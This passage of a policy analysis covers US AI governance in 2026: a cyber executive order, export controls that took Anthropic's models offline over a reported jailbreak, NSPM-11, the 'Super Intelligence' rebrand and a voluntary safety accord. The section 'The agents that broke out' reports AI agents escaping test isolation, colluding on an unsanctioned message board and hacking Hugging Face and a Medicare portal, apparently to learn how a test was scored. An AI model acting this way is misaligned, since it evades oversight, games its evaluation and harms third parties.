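Most of the order Trump signed on 2 June concerns defence against hackers. He gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and officials would find software flaws, verify them and distribute fixes.

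Section 3 of Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, gives officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" for frontier models and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is above the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is classified, developers may have to ask whether the order covers their model, whereas they could work out in advance whether Biden's computing threshold applied to them. The secrecy is sensible, because if the benchmark were published, foreign governments would learn which hacking skills the NSA worries about, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold.

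Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered. If so, it could give officials access for up to 30 days before handing the model to "trusted partners", such as a bank or an electricity company, which the developer and the government would choose together. Those partners could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before its wider release.

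An earlier draft, which the White House withdrew in May, allowed the government up to 90 days. For a developer that releases a new model every few months, 90 days could have been most of the time before a competitor overtook it. Thirty days is long enough to test a model's hacking ability and fix the worst flaws it finds, but it gives the government only a short time with a model that others lack. Officials who wanted to use the best models before anyone else would have had reason to keep the 90 days.

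Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one through this order anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it. The clause applies only to section 3, so it does not rule out officials using a different law to block a model.

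The Congressional Research Service saw other weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find every danger, and the sensitive details the government collected would attract attackers. The order also relied on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget.

### The order that took Fable offline

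Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used a different law, on export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive the company received on 12 June barred every foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly available version of Mythos with more safeguards. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

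The two sides explained the directive very differently. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the one jailbreak it had seen amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

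Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor. But as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, the government did not publish its directive, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified it. Anthropic said that it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear statutory process, but that the directive had not followed one.

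The government may have targeted foreigners because export law, which reaches only them, was probably the quickest law available. Officials may also have known that a ban on foreign users would in practice take the models away from everybody. The ban therefore does not necessarily show that the government was guarding an asset, although if misuse had been the only concern, an American criminal with a jailbreak should have worried officials nearly as much as a foreign one.

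The government began to relent within a fortnight, allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release. It also proposed a common scale, worked out with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

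On 26 June, without waiting for a directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and explained that the government had asked for it. Officials approved a general launch about twelve days later.

The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually favours less regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". They are right that by July two leading developers needed the government's consent, in practice, to release their best models. Unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, though, the developers could not find out what standard they had to meet or appeal if they failed.

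The administration therefore went further on the control test in practice than in its written policy. Officials had halted one frontier model, which no earlier administration had done, and delayed another by request. They said they acted in both cases because the model might be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### The framework of August

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time but decided not to publish it. The order had made only the benchmark and threshold secret, so many people had expected to read the rest. An official told Axios that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House meeting about the framework. The companies there accepted the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI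 rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Its contents are known mainly from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Nolan or to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

| Subject | Order of 2 June | Framework, as people briefed on it described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
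| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Officials in charge | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies review them |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to launch as possible |
| Security | Protection against hackers, leaks and disloyal staff | Secure storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access |
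| Trusted partners | Chosen by the developer and the government | Not known publicly |

The limits on employees' access may be the most important change. A developer's own staff usually work with a model for weeks or months before its release, and earlier rules had barely addressed what it might do in that time. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in an incident involving an unreleased model. If Nolan has interpreted the rule correctly, a company that submitted a model would have to restrict its own use of it during the review. That would be a real burden, particularly for a company that used its newest model to help build the next.

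The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to understand on security grounds. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones, and a voluntary American framework could not have covered those. But an American developer could publish the weights of a model that the NSA would have considered dangerous, and nobody could take them back. The framework apparently adds that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The administration had promoted American open models since 2025 and evidently did not want to discourage them. Some open-model developers were still unhappy, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

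Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied on the 2026 defence act, objected that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies know them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

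### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed his own memorandum on AI in national security, which rescinded Biden's NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", a stronger claim about AI than any earlier president had put into a directive.

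The rest of the text clearly refers to the dispute with Anthropic, although Trump did not name the company. He complained that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He then told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or stop the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The agencies also had to ensure that nobody could materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

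Part of this is ordinary prudence, because an army can't have its targeting software change overnight when a supplier updates a model in the cloud. But Anthropic had never had the technical ability to disable Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so a rule against remote shutdowns would not have settled the February dispute. The words "prevent use of" might have settled it, if officials read them to cover a contract that forbids certain uses. The memorandum forbids surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", whereas Anthropic had wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal.

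Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a pattern of acting against these policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year where national security needs it, and must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The exception implies that the government might depend on a company it had decided to punish, and the discussions about Mythos suggest that this was already happening.

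A week later the government itself caused the kind of interruption Trump wanted to prevent. The export controls led Anthropic to turn off Mythos for all users, apparently including some federal agencies, since agencies were among the first to get it back.

Trump was less forceful on protecting developers. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The government could share warnings about threats, help to vet staff, work with developers to find faults in models by attacking them, and improve the security of data centres. It would also help against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Like Biden, Trump set no security standard that a private laboratory had to meet, and nothing in the public text would stop a company from refusing to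 take part and leaving its weights poorly guarded.

Trump also asked for a plan, due within 90 days, to give national security agencies enough computing power. The plan was to include highly secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for military and intelligence uses. Agencies could customise commercial models, or develop AI themselves where commercial products were unsuitable. In principle, this would let the government train its own frontier model. But Trump presented in-house development as an exception for jobs with unusual security needs, and made the facilities conditional on funding that Congress had yet to provide.

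The memorandum does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It uses the general statutory definition of AI, which sets no minimum level of ability. It also gives no task to the committee on AGI that Congress had told the Pentagon to set up. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain more on the subject.

### Did the administration now see a decisive asset?

A "decisive and enduring" advantage is very nearly what a decisive strategic asset would give its holder. That phrase and the demand that nobody be able to cut off the armed forces' AI suggest that officials thought the country could not do without the technology. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic and the export ban suggest the same, whereas Biden had only asked developers to cooperate.

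Trump wrote that this advantage would come "through these efforts", meaning faster purchasing, better training, secure supplies and closer work with industry. These would help an army use AI well, but they would not by themselves stop China from doing the same with models a few months behind the American ones, so "enduring" looks more like a hope than a reasoned conclusion. The phrase also refers to AI as a whole, and an official could believe that AI will decide wars, as industrial capacity once did, without expecting AGI.

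The June order is even further from a policy on AGI, because it selects models by their ability to hack. It would exclude a system that could do the work of most scientists, lawyers and engineers but was mediocre at breaking into computers, and it might include a much narrower system that was good only at hacking. The reported framework refers to national security risks more broadly, which could include weapons research, but its vagueness makes this hard to judge.

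In May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Buying from several vendors fits a view of models as interchangeable goods, which is how Hegseth spoke of them in February. But a government also wants several suppliers of things it can't do without, such as jet engines, so that no single supplier can dictate terms. The policy is good evidence that officials didn't think any one company's model was decisive, but they may still have thought AI as a whole was.

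Turning to a competitor when a developer refuses also works only while several companies have models of similar quality. If one developer pulled far ahead, perhaps because its models had taken over most of its research, the Pentagon would have to accept that developer's terms or go back to the Defense Production Act, which a court might not let it use. The public directives of June 2026 do not require any official to prepare for that choice.

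## "Super Intelligence" as an official word: September to December 2026

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security does not mention superintelligence. On 29 September, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and executives of six companies signed a short agreement on safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. If Trump meant by the term what AI researchers mean by it, he had gone further than any earlier president in recognising the stakes.

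### What the order changed

*Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that he would officially rename AI. The law firm Wiley describes the resulting Executive Order 14434 in detail in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words unless amended.

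In the order, Trump argued that the name "artificial intelligence" was out of date. He wrote that the best current systems no longer just copy or automate separate pieces of human thinking, and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes this passage and the order's definition, which is much less ambitious. The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the U.S. Code. Congress enacted the Code's definition in January 2021, and it sets no minimum level of ability.

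So Trump justified the new name by what the best systems can do, then gave it to all of them. AI researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word widely known, meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The two usages overlap only at the very top:

| System | Superintelligence, as researchers use it | "Super Intelligence", under the order |
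|---|---|---|
| A filter that predicts which emails are junk | No | Yes |
| A self-taught chess program that beats every human player | No, because it can only play chess | Yes |
| A frontier model that finds software flaws better than most experts | No | Yes |
| An AGI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work | Not yet | Yes |
| A system far better than the best people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes |

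The definition may change. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing legal definition of AI, as Dickey notes. Broadly, Kratsios could either swap one term for the other, which would leave the law covering the same systems as before, or set a higher bar. A higher bar would bring the official meaning closer to the one researchers use, but systems below it would need another name, presumably "artificial intelligence" again.

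A stricter definition would also be risky to draft. Wiley lists several laws the change might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes behind federal AI research and standards. If Congress replaced the definition in those laws with a stricter one, ordinary AI could drop out of programmes meant to cover it.

Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios presented SI as an opportunity for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold innovation back. He also described American efforts to test models and prosecute people who misuse them. All of this had been administration policy when the technology was still called AI.

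### How the Pentagon and other agencies used it

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office, but the committee that Congress told the Pentagon to form to plan for AGI is still the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, because its name is in a statute. The Pentagon therefore has an office named for super intelligence and a committee planning for the possible arrival of AGI, which would be less capable. This is unlikely to confuse anyone at the Pentagon, but it shows that the new name has little to do with how capable the AI is.

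The change could cause more trouble in purchasing, because Wiley expects the new term to spread to requests for bids. An Army request for "SI" might mean a frontier model that can plan a campaign or a small program that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes. "AI" was just as vague, but people didn't take it as a claim about how clever the product was. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

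Civilian agencies have mostly complied, though not very thoroughly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

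The order has no force outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that had reached, or were close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Although Lieu was objecting to the order, he took superintelligence more seriously than its drafters had, because he wanted to reserve the word for systems at or near that level.

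### The agents that broke out

The accord had a more specific cause. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

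Other cases came to light over the following weeks. Anthropic reported four in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta also disclosed an incident. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, which the Australian government did not hear about until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

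None of these agents was an AGI, but the incidents gave politicians a new kind of evidence. In 2023 Biden's drafters had listed evasion of human control, which was then mostly a prediction, among the dangers of large models. In June 2026 Trump's officials were worried about what criminals and spies might do with Mythos. By August they had a case in which hundreds of agents had worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for.

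In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits the Hugging Face hack with starting the push for safety that led to the accord. Trump faced other pressures too. Amodei had been calling for the whole industry to slow down, voters of both parties were fighting new data centres in their towns, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Trump said the executives agreed at the same White House meeting to give more money to local schools or to help reduce energy costs near their data centres.

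### Four layers of control

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made promises to Biden in 2023, were not among the six. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of protection, which Mascellino describes:

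1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
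4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

American companies listed on the stock market check their accounts in much the same way, using internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Congress made much of this compulsory in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. But accountants have agreed rules about what correct accounts look like, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is aligned, so two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree. The AI companies did promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

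The layers would have been useful in the Hugging Face case. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team should have found the weakness and followed it up. If executives had still done nothing, the team should have told the board committee directly.

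But in Mascellino's account, all the reports go to a company's own directors rather than to the government. Some boards are also less independent than others. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its board.

The four layers, as reported, do not cover the theft of model weights, which the companies had promised Biden in 2023 they would guard against. The omission suggests that the negotiators thought of frontier models more as products that might misbehave than as assets a rival state might want to steal. The June memorandum had already offered willing companies help with security, so the negotiators may have thought the subject was covered.

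The accord created no legal duties or penalties. It states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but commits nobody to a date or a bill. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a Democratic bill for compulsory safety reviews. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Companies have a patchy record on the 2023 commitments, which is not encouraging.

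For now, the courts are more likely than the accord to make companies pay for a break-in. Duball describes a class action filed in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

### What the signatories said about it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised "tremendous self-policing" by the companies, and that morning he had promised never to stifle a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Asked about misuse, he said models were so complex that outsiders found them hard to examine, and that when people used them for harm "we are going to nab them". He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which can arrest or track a criminal who misuses a model but would be much less use against a model that attacked without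 being told to, as happened in July.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, still describes David Sacks as a Trump adviser. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. That fits his 2025 argument that the thing to fear was an alliance of corporate and state power. Amodei was less enthusiastic, calling the accord only "a start". He said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". But he also said that everyone had to work together to win the race "and win safely", so he did not reject Trump's picture of a contest with China.

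Anthropic, one of the signatories, had just described the stakes more bluntly than the accord does. Basu cites a Reuters report that the company, in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast, but investors were getting a franker account of superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, than federal agencies were.

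Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, because the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. His colleague Shri Narayanan, an engineer, thought the accord struck a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Jia's point seems stronger if AGI is close, since voluntary audits give a company little reason to stop when a rival is about to overtake it. If progress is slow, a year or two of voluntary audits might be a sensible way to learn which are worth making compulsory.

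### Does the word show recognition?

There is a reasonable case that the official use of "Super Intelligence" mattered. Officials had avoided terms such as "AGI" for years, probably in part because they sounded like science fiction. After September 2026 no official needed to be embarrassed about the subject. Trump had also said that the best systems had gone beyond automating separate pieces of human thought. His own Action Plan had not claimed anything so strong, and the 2021 commission had described the AI of its day as narrow. Trump's claim was much easier to defend after Mythos and the events of July than it would have been in 2023.

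Trump's remarks about China on 29 September support the same reading. He said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", which is close to describing a race for a decisive strategic asset. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump said he had not wanted to do more because the United States was leading: "Why would I want to do anything?"

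But a president who thought superintelligence was near would have wanted a way to tell it apart from everything else, and the order doesn't give him one. The White House's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. It also quotes Trump as saying that the country already leads in SI. These statements are easier to reconcile if SI is an industry than if it is a machine that nobody has built.

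The rest of the site supports the industrial reading. Its initiatives include school lessons, a competition for children, faster permits for data centres, and exports of the "full technology stack" to allies and partners. Its main argument, that "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards, is the Action Plan's claim about market share with "AI" changed to "SI". The site also describes orders on Super Intelligence "across President Trump's two terms", which applies the term to orders from before January 2021, when the most advanced language model open to outside developers was GPT-3.

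Trump's explanations of the name also sound more like branding than forecasting. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December. He had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense. He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful, but did not say of what.

The order therefore fails the naming test, even though it contains the word or something very like it, because its definition refers only to AI in general. Naming is supposed to show that officials have singled out a kind of system, and the order makes that harder to do. But it replaces only "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so officials who want to write about AGI can still use "artificial general intelligence", which is now clearer than the new term.

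The confusion over the term could matter in Congress. Bernie Sanders, who declared AI a "national emergency" in the first week of December, wants to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A voter who has seen a White House contest inviting children to explore super intelligence could easily think he wants to ban chatbots from schools. Supporters of a licensing bill or a pause would first have to explain which kind they meant.

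The name could also matter abroad. Luong's paper for the China commission showed how a loose translation can lead American readers to mistake China's "general AI" for AGI. The White House has now created the same problem in reverse. A Chinese official who reads that America is racing for Super Intelligence will probably take the words in their usual sense and conclude that the American state is seeking something China could not offset. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had warned that such a belief could lead a rival to sabotage. The United States would be running that risk because of a name, even though it has no programme to build superintelligence.

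### An intelligence chief in charge

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. The Super Intelligence Force that he announced on 4 October was probably the result. Giella, who calls it a task force, credits it with new guidance on corporate compliance. But the Justice Department published that guidance in the name of its own Super Intelligence Task Force, so Giella may have confused the two bodies. If she has, the guidance does not show what Clayton's Force did in its first two months.

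Trump picked an intelligence chief when he could have picked Kratsios, who was already responsible for science policy, or the commerce secretary, whose department tests frontier models. The director of national intelligence coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies, and is the president's main adviser on what they learn. Those agencies are the part of government best able to find out whether China is trying to build AGI and how far it has got. The Action Plan had mentioned this kind of intelligence only in passing, but Clayton could make it a priority.

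Someone like him is a natural choice for a government that sees AI as a security matter, but probably not for one that has decided to build AGI. Roosevelt put a science administrator and then an army engineer in charge of the atomic bomb, because they had to produce one. A director of national intelligence does not build things, and he has no general power to order an American company to stop a training run or hand over a model. He would have to persuade the companies, or ask the president to use some other law, as officials did with export controls in June.

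A more ordinary possibility is that Trump chose Clayton less for his office than for his experience. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises listed companies and their accounts, in Trump's first term, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. That experience might have made him a natural choice to oversee four layers of corporate audit, whatever post he held.

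Because intelligence agencies work in secret, the public may learn less about how the companies keep their promises than it would from a civilian regulator. But companies might tell Clayton things about their unreleased models that they would not publish, and he could compare what they said with what his agencies knew about Chinese models. A president would need that comparison to judge whether either country was close to AGI. Clayton's analysts would have to write it up without relying on the official term, because both countries have had Super Intelligence for years by the order's definition.

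## What the government spent, exported and left in private hands

Trump's choice of the term "Super Intelligence" is poor evidence of what his officials expected from AI, but their decisions about money, chips and companies may be better. A government that thought AGI was near and would be decisive would presumably fund it heavily, keep the necessary chips from rivals, secure control over the best models and guard their weights. If it did none of this, that would suggest it did not believe AGI was near and would be decisive.

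A government's actions are weaker evidence of its beliefs than they seem. Roosevelt understood early what an atomic bomb would mean, but at first spent only $6,000 on it. Departments also disagree, as the Treasury and the Commerce Department did over chips in 2026, so a government's actions may not reflect a single belief.

### The price of a Manhattan Project today

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year, it accounted for 0.4 per cent of national output and 1 per cent of federal spending.

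The share of output is the fairer measure of effort, because the economy is so much bigger now. Two figures from ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy, make it possible to convert that share into today's money. ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025) puts a 20 per cent cut in federal research and development (R&D) at $40.7 billion, which gives the total for 2025:

$40.7 billion ÷ 0.20 = $203.5 billion

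ITIF's *Government Funding the Unsung Hero of Innovation and Progress* (2025) puts federal R&D at 0.6 per cent of output, which gives the size of the economy:

$203.5 billion ÷ 0.006 ≈ $33.9 trillion

The Manhattan Project's peak share of that economy would be:

$33.9 trillion × 0.004 ≈ $136 billion a year

Both percentages are rounded, so the answer could be between about $110 billion and $165 billion. The share of federal spending gives a lower figure, because the wartime government took up much more of the economy than it does now. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* puts federal R&D at about $200 billion and 3 per cent of the budget, so 1 per cent of the budget is about $67 billion.

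| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of output, applied to today's economy | About $136 billion a year |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of federal spending, applied to today's budget | About $67 billion a year |
| All federal R&D, 2025 | About $203 billion |
| The 2021 commission's target for civilian AI research in 2026 | $32 billion |
| AI capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, 2025 | At least $350 billion |
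| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal year 2026 | $216 billion |

Federal spending on AI in fiscal 2026 and 2027 was almost certainly far below the Manhattan share of $136 billion a year. The exact total is hard to determine because intelligence budgets are secret and the Pentagon pays for much of its AI inside weapons programmes, but the visible parts are small. The 2021 commission's target for civilian research was less than a quarter of the Manhattan share, and in January 2025 funding was still far short of that target. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, which would have had to grow about 75-fold to reach the Manhattan share. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year.

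A secret programme to make up the difference would be harder to conceal than the Manhattan Project was. According to the Congressional Research Service, by February 1944 the leaders of Congress had given the War Department something like a blank cheque for a project they knew nothing about. A modern equivalent would cost two-thirds as much as all federal R&D, and it would need huge numbers of chips from a company whose sales investors examine every quarter. The Conference Board notes that national security and biomedical research already take nearly three-quarters of the R&D budget. That leaves little more than $50 billion for everything else, so only the defence budget could contain such a programme.

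A small budget is still weaker evidence that officials doubted the stakes than these comparisons suggest. Officials approved the atomic bomb project on a first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, one-fifteenth of what it eventually cost.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also likened it to the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). These comparisons made the mission sound like the state AGI programme that the China commission had proposed a year earlier.

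The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI in research. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and instruments with the government's scientific data, so that AI systems can help plan experiments and learn from the results. Darío Gil, the mission's director, called it "a scientific instrument for the ages" in the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Trump's executive order did not set a defined budget, Scientific American noted, and he signed it after agencies had made massive cuts to research grants.

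The mission's target suggests that its planners did not expect AGI within the next few years. The Department of Energy wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7 per cent growth a year. That would be remarkable by historical standards, but someone who expected AGI that soon would expect much more, since an AGI could be copied thousands of times and set to work on research.

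The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1970s oil crises. Most observers judged the energy research less successful. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer for the result. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it could succeed only if private buyers wanted the results. Genesis looks more like the energy programmes, because its stated priorities are national security, scientific discovery and energy, and no single test would show that it had finished.

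### Companies were already paying

An official who believed in AGI could reasonably have looked at private spending and decided that the state need not add to it. AI, unlike the atomic bomb, has paying customers. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about two and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share of output. Nvidia's revenue alone, which Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives as $215.94 billion, was larger than the whole federal R&D budget. (Much of that revenue is the same money, since the four companies buy Nvidia's chips.)

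This reply mostly succeeds, so the size of the federal budget is a poor test of how seriously the government takes AGI, and what the government buys is a better one. Companies have little reason to pay for spies who can judge how far China has got, or for a plan for what to do if a model proves decisive, and both cost little compared with data centres. Yet the Pentagon's AGI committee had no budget of its own, and Congress had still not funded the secure computing facilities that Trump asked for in June 2026.

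Private funding can also disappear. On 2 December 2026 Nvidia's shares stood almost 38 per cent below their high of the previous year, according to Gayed. The fall had several possible causes and does not mean that companies were about to stop building. But a government that regarded AGI as vital would want a plan in case they did.

### Chips: from quotas to sales

In its last major decision on AI, the Biden administration set out to ration computing power worldwide. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced what became known as the AI diffusion rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and more than 120 countries in between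 faced national limits on computing power.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The chip industry and several allies had objected to the rule. Withdrawing it left a gap in the controls on sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, which the rule had governed. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for those sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been sold this way by then.

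Trump then allowed some sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and AMD its comparable MI325X, if the government received 25 per cent, as the law firm Pillsbury records. The H200 was powerful but no longer Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, and now they would consider each application. The exporter had to show that:

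- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- making the chips would not use factory capacity needed for American buyers;
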